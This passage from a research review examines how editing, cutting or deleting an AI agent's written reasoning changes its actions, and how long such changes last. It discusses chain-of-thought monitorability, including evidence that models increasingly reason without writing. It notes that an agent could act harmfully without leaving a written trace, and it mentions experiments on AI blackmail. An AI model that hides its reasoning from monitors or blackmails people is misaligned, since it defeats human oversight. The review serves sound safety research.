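Some of the difference comes from the methods, since forcing a move measures the model's current preference and a probe measures anything that helps predict the decision. The tasks probably matter too. A missing tool is easy to spot from the prompt, but whether a remark would help a conversation is a matter of judgement.

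Mendi and Bent also cut the reasoning off halfway and made the model decide, which changed 27.7% of its decisions. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length, 40.3% of decisions changed. Without reasoning, the model speaks at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent, and nearly all the changed decisions were towards speaking. Much of the effect came from disrupting the reasoning, which pushed the model back towards speaking, so the 27.7% doesn't show how much the content of the missing half mattered.

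The two conditions differ by 12.6 percentage points, which is the paper's estimate of how much the content contributes. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved decisions that changed with the neutral text. An experiment on the coding agent needs the same control. Without it, if the agent opens a different file after someone deletes its reasoning at turn 5, we can't tell whether the sentence about the parser mattered or the agent acts differently whenever its reasoning is missing.

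This estimate also varied between training runs. Mendi and Bent trained the model further with a reward for correct decisions, in three runs with different random seeds. The content contributed 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. In the negative case, half of the real reasoning preserved fewer decisions than neutral text did. When they added a reward for decisions that changed if the reasoning was cut, the content contributed 6.3 to 11.0 points, no improvement on the original model. We may therefore learn little about the next version of a model by measuring the current one, even if the developer follows the same recipe.

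### What newer models can do without writing

The probes and steering experiments used small models, and the largest current models may need written reasoning less. The UK AI Security Institute tests for this before models go on sale. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

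The clearest figures are for mathematics. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the institute's report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, without written working. Models the institute tested earlier managed problems of about six minutes at most. On a different, broader set of tasks, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that the earlier GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models could answer at that rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

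The trend may well continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without text to some changes in architecture and to base models that predict text more accurately. Developers have strong reasons to build more accurate base models regardless of the effect on monitoring.

None of this shows that models ignore the reasoning they write. The tests measure what a model can do when it writes nothing, and they use self-contained questions instead of agent episodes. But a single step in an episode is often much easier than a 40-minute mathematics problem. An engineer who has read an error trace can choose which file to open in a few seconds. A model that can make the same choice without writing may not need written reasoning for that action, but it may still need it to plan a long repair.

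### Enough to change an action, but not needed for it

An agent can follow an edited sentence and still not have needed the original one. Two comparisons separate these properties for the coding agent:

sway = P(opens table | sentence blames table) − P(opens table | original sentence)

need = P(opens parser | original sentence) − P(opens parser | neutral filler)

Suppose that the error trace from turn 4 names a function in the parser, and that an experiment gives these invented results.

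| Reasoning at turn 5 | Opens the parser | Opens the time-zone table |
|---|---|---|
| Blames the parser (original) | 95% | 2% |
| Neutral filler | 92% | 3% |
| Blames the time-zone table | 30% | 65% |

The sway is 63 percentage points and the need is only 3. Normally the trace and the sentence both point to the parser, and the trace alone is nearly always enough for the agent to choose it. When the replacement sentence points elsewhere, the agent mostly follows the sentence.

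An agent may need its reasoning as a whole even if editing any one sentence has little effect on its next action. For example, if finding a fault takes a page of date calculations, the agent may fail without them. But it might still find the fault after one line is changed, because it could notice the error and correct it.

Most of the large effects in this literature are measurements of sway, or how much written reasoning can change what the agent does. These include the effects of the suggestions in the grid world and of the inserted sentences that reduced blackmail in the experiments of Macar and colleagues. The filler experiment of Mendi and Bent is closer to a measure of need, or how much the agent depends on writing its reasoning out, and its effect was much smaller. The difference matters for safety monitoring because an agent with high sway and low need can carry out a harmful action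 without writing anything about it first, even if it would have followed a written plan.

### What the final answer leaves out

Some studies of agents have drawn strong conclusions about reasoning without examining actions. *Project Ariadne* contradicted the first reasoning step of an agent built on GPT-4o and used another model to judge whether the final answer changed. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of mathematics questions. The paper uses the term "Reasoning Theater" for reasoning that could be contradicted without changing the answer, and considers it unnecessary for recalling facts.

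The numbers warrant caution. The paper describes a set of 500 questions, but its discussion of the results refers to 30 pieces of reasoning, with unchanged answers in 76.7% of them. Even allowing for rounding, the three percentages require at least 40 cases.

A more serious problem is that the edits did affect the agent's later reasoning. The paper notes that the agent often spotted the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original answer. In one example, the edited reasoning denied that humans cause global warming, yet the final answer was almost identical to the original. These agents took no actions in which such a detour could have shown up. The experiment therefore shows that a model can still reach its original answer to a familiar question after one false step, but not whether reasoning guides what an agent does. The low figure for mathematics fits the finding of Lanham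 and colleagues that reasoning changed far more answers to algebra problems than to science questions.

*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a NeurIPS 2025 study, aims to measure a more useful outcome, which is whether the available evidence supports the final answer. It compares answers given with the original reasoning, with edited reasoning, and with no reasoning. This could detect an edit that leads the agent to misuse what it has found, even if the answer still sounds right.

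However, the design keeps the evidence fixed, so it can't detect whether an edit changes what the agent looks up, such as which file the coding agent opens.

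## Deleting earlier reasoning and how agents make up for it

By turn 9, the coding agent's sentence about the date parser is retained reasoning, and the agent has already acted on it. An experimenter can delete the sentence to find out whether the agent still needs it. Developers also want to know this, because an agent sends its whole trajectory back to the model at every turn and old reasoning takes up space. Some deletion experiments are therefore much larger than those that rewrite a thought, and many run complete episodes with live tools.

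In several of these experiments, deleting earlier reasoning barely changes the success rate. But the agents often reason at greater length, take more turns or reread files, so a steady success rate doesn't show that the deleted reasoning was useless.

### Two coding agents without their earlier reasoning

In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both agents used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Mini-SWE-agent has only a shell, while Trae agent also has a file viewer and an editor.

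The researchers deleted reasoning, tool results, or both along with the tool call. They either replaced a turn's entire passage with a one-line note or removed randomly chosen tokens, leaving fragments. They varied the amount deleted, from 25% to 100%, and the delay before deletion. In half of the settings they always left the last two turns intact, and in the other half they deleted material before the next model call. Each agent attempted every task once in each of the 42 settings and five times without edits for comparison, for a total of 9,400 runs.

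The researchers always deleted reasoning after the tool call had run, so the deletion couldn't change the action that the reasoning had led to. Even when they deleted it without delay, the agent could write a thought and act on it, but the thought was gone by the next turn. The table shows what happened when they deleted all the reasoning they could.

| Reasoning deleted | Mini-SWE-agent: tasks solved | Mini-SWE-agent: median run | Trae agent: tasks solved | Trae agent: median run |
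|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of five runs) | 72.6 | 31.5 turns | 74.6 | 42.5 turns |
| All older than two turns | 74 | 11% longer | 72 | 4% shorter |
| All, immediately | 75 | 105% longer | 77 | 35% longer |

Smaller deletions gave similar results. With delayed reasoning deletion, agents did not solve significantly fewer tasks or have significantly longer runs in any of the 14 evaluations. With immediate deletion, they solved significantly fewer tasks in one of the 14 (six fewer) and had significantly longer runs in seven.

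With 100 tasks, the smallest loss that the study could distinguish from chance was about six tasks. Deleting reasoning might therefore make an agent fail two or three more tasks in every hundred without the study detecting it. The intervals also leave out variation between runs of the same task, since each setting had only one run per task.

### Tool results mattered more, but the comparison is uneven

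Deleting tool results did far more harm, mainly when there was no delay. With the two-turn delay, the agents still solved 69 and 70 tasks after losing every older result, although Trae agent's median run grew by 73%. Without the delay, Mini-SWE-agent solved 14 tasks and Trae agent solved none.

This doesn't show that reasoning is less useful per word than tool results. Reasoning takes up much less of these trajectories, so deleting all of it removes far less text, and Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues didn't match the amounts deleted.

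Immediate deletion also means something different in the two cases. By the time it removes a passage of reasoning, the agent has used that passage to choose a tool call. But it removes a tool result before the agent has read it even once. An agent that loses every result this way never sees the contents of a file. (The 14 tasks that Mini-SWE-agent solved in this condition may owe something to clues in the bug reports, or to public fixes that the model remembered from training.)

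### Reasoning again and reading again

Agents whose earlier reasoning was deleted wrote more new reasoning per turn, about twice as many words as usual after delayed deletion and about five times as many after immediate deletion. Mini-SWE-agent also took about twice as many turns when all its reasoning was deleted immediately. If the fivefold increase holds for that setting, a typical run contained around ten times as much reasoning as an unedited one, and the agent solved almost the same number of tasks.

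Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues also measured how often the agents reread files. They counted a read as a repeat if at least 80% of its lines had already appeared in an earlier read. In unedited runs, repeats made up 19% of Mini-SWE-agent's reads and 9% of Trae agent's. Deleting all reasoning immediately raised both shares to 1.9 times their usual level, while delayed deletion had no consistent effect. The agents apparently reread files mainly when they lost the conclusions they had just drawn from them.

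When tool results were deleted, there is good evidence that the agents' extra work replaced them. Some settings deleted the results from randomly chosen turns and kept the rest, so the deleted and retained results should have been equally useful on average. The agents reread deleted file contents 1.5 to 5 times as often as retained ones.

The evidence for reasoning is weaker because the study counted words without checking whether the new reasoning restated the deleted reasoning. Other factors could have made the agents reason longer, such as the note telling them that something was missing. An experimenter could check by searching the new text for the deleted content, as Macar and colleagues do when they measure the resilience of single sentences.

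DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes similar behaviour. Discarding earlier reasoning made the model reason through the entire problem again for each later tool call, so the company began keeping the reasoning until the user's next message.

In March 2026, a bug made Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, repeatedly delete its earlier reasoning. The tool was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic said this "made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive". This was not a controlled test, and for part of the same period the tool's default reasoning effort was also lower.

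The extra work can cost more than the deletion saves. Model providers charge much less for text that repeats the beginning of the previous request, and deleting an old passage removes the discount from everything after it. Taking this into account, Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues estimate that delayed deletion of all reasoning raised costs by 44% for Mini-SWE-agent and 22% for Trae agent. Immediate deletion raised them to about 4 times the usual level for Mini-SWE-agent and 1.7 times for Trae agent. Lost discounts, longer runs and extra reasoning together explain part of these increases.

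### Why the same success rate can hide a loss

If the coding agent still fixes the date bug after its turn-5 sentence is deleted, it may no longer have needed the sentence, or it may have worked the idea out again from the error trace.

A small test in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) shows how this can happen. They restored an agent, also based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to a point where it had written the relevant code to disk, and let it continue with or without its earlier reasoning. It scored 0.759 either way, but wrote 2.5 times as much new reasoning when the earlier reasoning was missing. They conclude that reasoning becomes more replaceable once its results are in a file, which seems right, although the agent still did extra work to replace it.

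The best way to tell whether an agent doesn't need its earlier reasoning or can redo it is to delete that reasoning and stop the agent from reasoning again. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) did this with two small Qwen models in *Computation, Not Memory*. The agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. A background process occasionally locked or unlocked a file and reported which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could always work out the file's state from the event history, which stayed in view.

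The researchers took 400 saved decisions for each model and either kept the agent's earlier reasoning and replies or deleted them, leaving only the commands. They then either let the model reason before its next command or made it act directly. The table shows how many times per 100 decisions the model issued a command to move or delete a locked file.

| Model and current decision | Earlier reasoning deleted | Earlier reasoning kept |
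|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, acts directly | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasons first | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, acts directly | 9.75 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasons first | 1.00 | 0.75 |

If we looked only at the agents that could reason first, the earlier reasoning would seem almost useless. Among those that had to act directly, deleting it caused several times as many errors. The difference between the two losses is a measure of how much fresh reasoning makes up for the deletion:

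compensation = (loss when the agent can't reason again) − (loss when it can)

For Qwen3-8B this is (5.25 − 1.25) − (0.50 − 0.00) = 3.5 errors per 100 decisions, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 5.9. For Qwen3.5-9B it is 8.25. The measure is imperfect because agents that kept their old reasoning and acted directly also attempted fewer moves, so they had fewer chances to make this error.

An average can also stay the same because deletion helps in some cases and hurts in others. In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi chose moments when the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced that it had switched to locked. When Qwen3-8B had to act directly, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its earlier notes in view and in 10 of 75 without them. The coding agent could likewise do better without its remark about the parser if a later test had shown that the parser was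 fine.

### MiniMax's opposite result

The Chinese developer MiniMax reports that its M2 model does much worse without its earlier reasoning. MiniMax (2025) published these scores in November of that year:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
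| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The company had a practical reason to publish these figures. Many developers were using M2 through software that didn't send its reasoning back to the model, and MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025) attributes much of the disappointing performance users had reported to this. The figures come without the number of runs or any intervals, so we can't tell how much of each difference is due to chance. A gap of 23 points is unlikely to be noise on a benchmark of reasonable size, but a gap of 2.2 points could be.

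The technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the same comparison and again reports gains from keeping the reasoning, but gives no figures. It lists software engineering among the tasks with particularly large gains, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.2-point gain in the earlier post.

The two sets of results on software bugs don't conflict, because Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues could easily have missed a loss of 2.2 points with only 100 tasks. M2's much larger losses on customer service and web searches need explaining.

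### Task, model, delay and turn limit

The losses probably depend a good deal on the type of task, because they varied about tenfold within a single model. A coding agent's progress ends up in files and test results, which it can read again. In a long web search, the agent's reasoning may be the only record of which candidates it has ruled out and why.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence for this. They checked whether agents worked something out again, reasoned further or changed their plan after various points in their trajectories. Agents did so after 67% of the points where a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, compared with 36% of the others. Within the same task, the gap was about 20 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 37, so its size is very uncertain.

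Other results from the same researchers fit less well. On 80 tasks covering code, office work, security and the web, immediately deleting each turn's reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score from 62.7 to 71.8. But deleting a random 5% of the reasoning also raised it, to 68.0, and cut the text the model had to read by more than half. Such a small deletion seems unlikely to help that much. The unedited runs may have gone badly, especially on security tasks, where every kind of deletion raised the score by at least 17 points.

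Training is another possible cause. MiniMax trained M2 on trajectories that alternate between reasoning and actions, and a model that has learned to rely on its old reasoning may be slow to rebuild it. Similarly, a model trained to reason between tool calls in *DeepTool* (2026) did better on all seven benchmarks when it kept its earlier reasoning. But DeepSeek's V4 models also keep all their reasoning in conversations that use tools (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), and V4-Flash still did well on software bugs without it. So normally working with retained reasoning can't be enough to make a model fail without it.

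Models do differ enormously, though. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, applied the same deletion to eight open models on a benchmark of tool-using conversations. They removed the reasoning from before the user's latest message and kept any that the model had written since. The effect ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3. Size didn't explain it, since three models with 32 billion parameters had very different results:

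| Model | Success with reasoning kept | Success with reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |

Qwen3's standard chat format already removes reasoning from earlier turns, which may be why deleting it did not affect Qwen3-32B. An unfamiliar history format, rather than the loss of useful notes, may have caused Baichuan-M2-32B's fall to almost zero. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler would help to test this.

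Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B completed one task in 6 tool calls with its earlier reasoning and in 410 without it. On another task, it needed only one extra call without the reasoning. Each comparison is a single pair of runs, so these results don't show how often such large increases happen.

The effect of deleting earlier reasoning can differ between setups, even for the same model. Li and colleagues found no clear effect for Qwen3-8B, with an interval from a 2.2-point loss to a 3.2-point gain after deletion. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning improved this model's results by roughly 3% to 5% on multi-turn tasks from the same benchmark family.

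The delay before reasoning is deleted could also matter. MiniMax removed all earlier reasoning before every model call, whereas a two-turn delay keeps the most recent reasoning, which may be the most useful. When Wang and colleagues restored an agent partway through an office task, it scored 0.872 whether they kept all its reasoning or only the latest. Deleting only the latest reduced the score to 0.760. But they tested only one situation, and both coding agents solved as many bugs as usual even with no delay. The lack of a delay therefore can't explain M2's losses unless the task or the model also contributed.

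If deleting reasoning makes an agent take more turns, a turn limit could cause it to fail tasks it would otherwise finish. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues allowed 200 turns, so Mini-SWE-agent could take twice as long as usual and still finish. When all its reasoning was deleted immediately, its median run took about 65 turns. AgentDiet, an earlier study of how to shorten trajectories, used the same 100 tasks but allowed only 50 turns. That limit would have cut off more than half of the runs with deleted reasoning, and the deletion might have seemed to make the agent much less capable. MiniMax's post gives no turn limits, so we can't tell whether they contributed to its results.

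Separating these causes would require running M2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same bugs and customer-service tasks, with identical deletions and turn limits. Recording how many turns each model takes and how much new reasoning it writes would show whether M2 fails to rebuild the deleted reasoning or rebuilds it but runs out of turns.

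## Whether a change grows or fades over a long task

An agent can undo a deletion within a turn or two by writing the thought again. The effect of a replaced thought can last longer, because what the agent finds next may either remove the effect or extend it. Suppose the coding agent reads "the fault is in the time-zone table" at turn 5 and opens that file. If the table looks normal and the next test error is still in the parser, the agent may return to the parser at turn 7 and behave from then on as it would in a placebo run. But it may also find an odd-looking entry, change it, see new tests fail and spend the next twenty turns repairing the damage.

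### A simple model

The model below is an illustration and doesn't describe any real agent. At each step, a run is either on its original course or off it. A run that is off course returns with probability *r*, and a run that is on course strays with probability *s*. If *p*ₜ is the share of runs off course at step *t*, then

*p*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *r*)*p*ₜ + *s*(1 − *p*ₜ) = *s* + (1 − *r* − *s*)*p*ₜ

Edited and placebo runs both follow this rule. Subtracting one from the other cancels the standalone *s* term, so the gap between them shrinks to (1 − *r* − *s*) times its previous size at each step.

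Suppose the edit immediately sends half of the edited runs off course, while all the placebo runs are still on course. The gap is then 0.50. With *s* at 0.05, this is the position ten steps later:

| After ten steps | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited runs off course | 22% | 70% |
| Placebo runs off course | 19% | 40% |
| Gap | 0.03 | 0.30 |

When *r* is 0, no run returns, yet the gap between edited and placebo runs still narrows from 50 to 30 percentage points because placebo runs stray too. A shrinking gap is therefore not enough to show that agents correct themselves. The experimenter also has to check whether the share of edited runs that are off course falls, and here it rises from 50% to 70%.

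Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* how small error rates limit long tasks when a model never corrects its mistakes. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *t* steps without error with probability *p*ᵗ. Its success rate falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is 69 steps when *p* is 99%. They offer this as a simplification and then show that real error rates change during a task.

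The gap in this model can never grow, because (1 − *r* − *s*) always lies between −1 and 1. The gap can grow only if the rates depend on what has already happened. For example, one error might make the next more likely, or a run might become harder to bring back the longer it has been off course. The consequences can grow even while the gap shrinks, for instance if the few runs still off course keep changing more files.

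Data on ordinary mistakes suggest that *r* varies. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) catalogued 1,403 errors that agents made without interference while using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) before the recording ended, often within a few steps. If *r* were the same for every error, the agents should have recovered from most of the rest a few steps later. Some errors probably came too near the end of a run for that, but it also seems likely that agents undo some errors easily and others hardly ever.

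That difference matters over a long task. If no more runs stray and every diverted run returns with probability 0.2 per step, 11% of the diverted runs are still off course after ten steps. If instead half of them return with probability 0.4 per step and the other half never do, the average rate at the start is the same, but 50% are still off course after ten steps. In the second case, an experimenter who estimated *r* from the first few steps would badly underestimate how long the effect lasts.

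### Actions that nobody can undo

The model also treats a run that returns to its original course as equivalent to one that never left it. If the coding agent emails a customer about a time-zone fault and then goes back to the parser, its next action may match the placebo runs exactly, even though the customer has already received the email.

Suppose that at each step off course, an agent has a 20% chance of returning and a 5% chance of doing something irreversible, such as sending an email. Then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 20% of diverted runs send the email before they return. If the edit initially raises the share of runs that are off course by 50 percentage points, it permanently raises the share that have sent the email by 10 points. This difference remains even after the next actions of edited and unedited agents have become indistinguishable.

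A change that the agent could reverse will also last if the agent never looks at it again. Pakhomov and colleagues collected source episodes before editing anything. Agents declared 1,074 grid-filling tasks finished in these episodes, but in 393 of them (37%) the grid still held a wrong value that the agent had entered and a tool had confirmed as saved.

Their experiment on edited histories also gives a rare measurement at two points in time. The advantage of the truthful note over the rewritten tool call, with each measured against its own control, shrank only slightly, from 26 percentage points after six steps to 22 points when the continuations ended, after at most 24 steps. Both edits stayed in the text the model read, and the wrong value stayed in the grid until the agent replaced it, so there was little to make the two groups' results converge.

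### Starting agents partway through good and bad runs

The experiment closest to a long-lasting edit of reasoning replaced whole turns. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt scientific tasks many times and kept the successful and failed runs. They then started new runs from either the first one or two turns of an old run or all but its last one or two. The harness repeated the old tool calls in the live environment, so the environment matched the copied turns and the agent had no sign that they came from another run. They used tasks that the agent solved between 20% and 80% of the time, and ran 15 trials in each condition.

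The outcome depended on the kind of task. When the agent had to build a machine-learning pipeline, one or two turns from a successful run raised its success rate above the baseline, and more turns raised it further. Turns from failed runs did little harm, and the success rate stayed at 40% or more.

In two other tasks, the agent had to form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra or ions in a solution. Giving it early turns from a successful run barely raised its success rate, which jumped only when it received almost the entire run. Giving it almost all of a failed run reduced the rate to 12% or less.

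This design can't establish that agents recover from early mistakes but not late ones. A failed run may have gone wrong only at turn 15, so its first two turns could be as good as a successful run's, with no mistake to recover from. The late starting points also supplied far more text and left less work to do. In the ion task, the agent has a limited amount of solution, so a failed run may have used up part of what it needed.

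Ríos-García and colleagues conclude from the poor results that erroneous reasoning strongly anchors the agent. But the supplied turns contained tool calls and their outputs as well as reasoning, and any of the three could be responsible. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the reasoning by keeping the calls and outputs of a failed run and rewriting only the thoughts between them.

A plausible reason for the difference between tasks is that a pipeline has a well-known sequence of steps. An agent can carry out the next step correctly even after a poor start, whereas a wrong guess about a molecule affects which tests seem worth doing next. It is less likely that agents paid more attention to evidence when building pipelines. In the study's analysis of ordinary runs, agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 82% of runs on procedural tasks such as the pipeline, compared with 60% on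 the hypothesis tasks.

### Altered plans and stored facts

In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) altered text that is closer to retained reasoning. Their agent keeps a notebook containing a plan that lists which parts of the task are done, along with facts it has confirmed. It can also clear its context, keeping only the question, its instructions and the notebook. The researchers took successful runs, changed a notebook entry by hand and watched whether the agent noticed.

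- **A plan changed just after the agent wrote it.** The agent adopted the new plan without objection and followed it to the end.
- **A fact changed several steps after the agent confirmed it.** The agent often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in its context.
- **A fact from before the agent cleared its context.** The agent never recovered, because the evidence was gone.

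Zhu and colleagues report no counts, so these observations describe a few runs and don't establish rates. Their explanation is convincing for facts, since an agent can check a fact only if it has something to check it against. It also fits the plan, because at the start of a task the agent has no evidence that a reasonable plan is wrong, and it gathers later evidence by following the altered plan. But following a different plan isn't necessarily harmful, since several plans may lead to the same answer.

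The same study contains a natural example of a change that grew. An agent had to answer a question with six links, starting with a company. At turn 5 it chose Coca-Cola instead of Bumble Bee Seafoods, which led it to Atlanta instead of San Diego and then to the wrong band. It spent more than thirty turns looking for a song that doesn't exist and gave up at turn 47. Each failed search was evidence against the choice of company, but the agent kept changing its search terms rather than reconsidering the company. A second agent, with the same model and the notebook, solved the question in 36 turns. Zhu and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a notebook changes the outcome.

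These cases suggest that how long an edit affects the coding agent depends on both its timing and the evidence available. At turn 5 the agent can see the error trace, so a false statement about the fault may not last. An altered plan at turn 1, such as "check the data files before the code", could affect the episode for much longer.

### False tool results and altered arguments

Experiments that change tool results or tool calls don't edit reasoning, but they offer larger samples. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* started with successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across 3,175 runs with three models, the agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that were judged. In 54.8% of the judged runs, well over half of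 the recoveries, it did so without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong.

A silent recovery is hard to interpret. The agent may have found the right fact in a later search, or the model may have known the answer from training and disregarded the tool. Failures are also ambiguous, because a placebo run restarted from a successful episode would sometimes fail too. The differences between models are easier to interpret. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 71% to 78%.

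Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found much less recovery after changing one argument of the agent's first tool call. The agent might ask for the weather in London, and the software would request Manchester instead. Across 1,085 pairs of runs on the same task and model, the error rate was 52.4% without the change and 74.5% with it. In pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none of its calls failed validation, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

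Of the 516 tasks that agents completed correctly without the change, 286 (55%) went wrong with it. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. Some of the 286 are due to chance, since another 47 tasks went from wrong to right, but the contrast with HotpotQA is still large.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A HotpotQA agent can search again, and the facts it needs are public. Gurram's agents worked with simulated weather, invented patients and similar data, so neither the model's training nor a second source could supply the correct value. An agent could detect the error only by noticing that what came back didn't match what it had asked for. Several of the models were also old or small.

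Whether an effect appears to last depends strongly on how it is scored. Gurram's main figures come from a program that checked the calls, their arguments and the values in the answer. When three language models judged the same pairs against the benchmark's reference texts, which describe the task without giving the answer, errors rose by only 2.5 points. An earlier version of the study divided propagation into stages. Gurram withdrew that analysis after finding that only runs with wrong answers could count as reaching the second stage, which made the next step to a wrong answer certain by definition.

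### Following a change turn by turn

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, come closest to directly measuring whether a change grows or fades. They divided 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, each with its own instruction and information, and ran eight recent models on original and altered versions. The alterations changed what the agent received rather than its own reasoning, for example by misquoting data, contradicting an earlier result or suggesting an unsuitable method.

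Evaluators compared the two versions at each turn and recorded where the altered run first got worse. Of the effects that lasted beyond that turn, 17.1% disappeared later and 82.9% were still present at the end. The low recovery figure partly reflects the short tasks, which gave effects little time to fade. If an effect typically had five turns left, 17.1% corresponds to about 4% of the remaining effects disappearing each turn. The figure also leaves out effects that lasted only one turn, and the design favours persistence because each turn builds on earlier answers.

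Some changes had no visible effect at first. When Lyu and colleagues altered a citation, 74% of the resulting failures appeared only after at least two more turns. For altered data, the figure was 58%. The agent carried the false information along until a later calculation needed it. The two-state model can't represent this delay, because the run looks on course in the meantime. A coding agent might likewise record a wrong file path at turn 5 and first use it at turn 12, so an experimenter who stopped at turn 8 would report no effect.

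Later alterations often did more harm than earlier ones. A suggestion to use an unsuitable method reduced the success rate by about 31 points when it came early and 37 points when it came late. This is consistent with some effects fading, because the agent has more turns to correct an early change.

### Errors in the model's own history

Sinha and colleagues tested whether one error makes the next more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so they didn't count earlier errors again.

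Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Larger model size helped with long histories but not with faulty ones, and even models with over 200 billion parameters lost accuracy. In the illustration's terms, straying once raised *s* for every later step, which is one way a change can grow.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards may have made the models focus on the task instead of continuing the earlier pattern. They also point out that the software had removed the reasoning from earlier turns. An agent that keeps its old reasoning may therefore be more easily affected by a planted error, since the error would come with an argument for it.

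Newer tests show the same tendency to repeat errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult science questions after showing them wrong answers drawn at random from the available options. Models that then answered wrongly often repeated one of the planted answers. The models also became more confident after seeing answers in their context, even incorrect ones. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes agents built on small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Clearing the failed attempt from the context leaves the agent no failed call to copy, but it also removes the error message that explains what went wrong.

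This complicates the lesson from the altered notebook. Keeping the full history lets an agent check a false statement against its source, but it also leaves the false statement where the model can copy it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the history also contains evidence against the error. But having that evidence isn't enough. Sinha's models had the dictionary in view and could have recalculated the total, yet those that didn't reason still got worse.

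### Conditions that favour recovery or growth

A changed thought fades only if the agent finds evidence against it, notices the conflict, and acts on it while the damage can still be undone.

Agents notice an error message much more easily than a plausible wrong value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in tools across 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a well-formed wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected the wrong value. For the coding agent, the effect of a false statement should fade sooner if it leads to a crash than if it leads to a slightly wrong date.

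Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee recovery. In the same study, two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time, and recovery fell clearly below that level only when a tool was missing, to 39.9%. Models trained to reason replanned more than similar models without that training, but recovered no more often. Reasoning protected Sinha's models against errors in the history of an arithmetic task, but that benefit may not extend to faults in tools.

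Ordinary coding runs provide similar evidence. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Before recovery became impossible, 92% of successful runs responded to an error signal, compared with 37% of failed ones. The failed runs may have contained harder errors, so the difference doesn't show that responding would have saved them. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) finds that agents that operate a computer through its screen can often recover but don't do so reliably. The return rate therefore depends partly on how an agent uses its abilities, not just on what it can do.

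Some agents keep an earlier belief even after seeing evidence against it. In *Seeing Isn’t Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues call this "belief inertia" and report it in agents that act in simulated physical environments. Plans seem particularly prone to it, because a single observation seldom refutes a whole plan. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs and found that planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks got longer.

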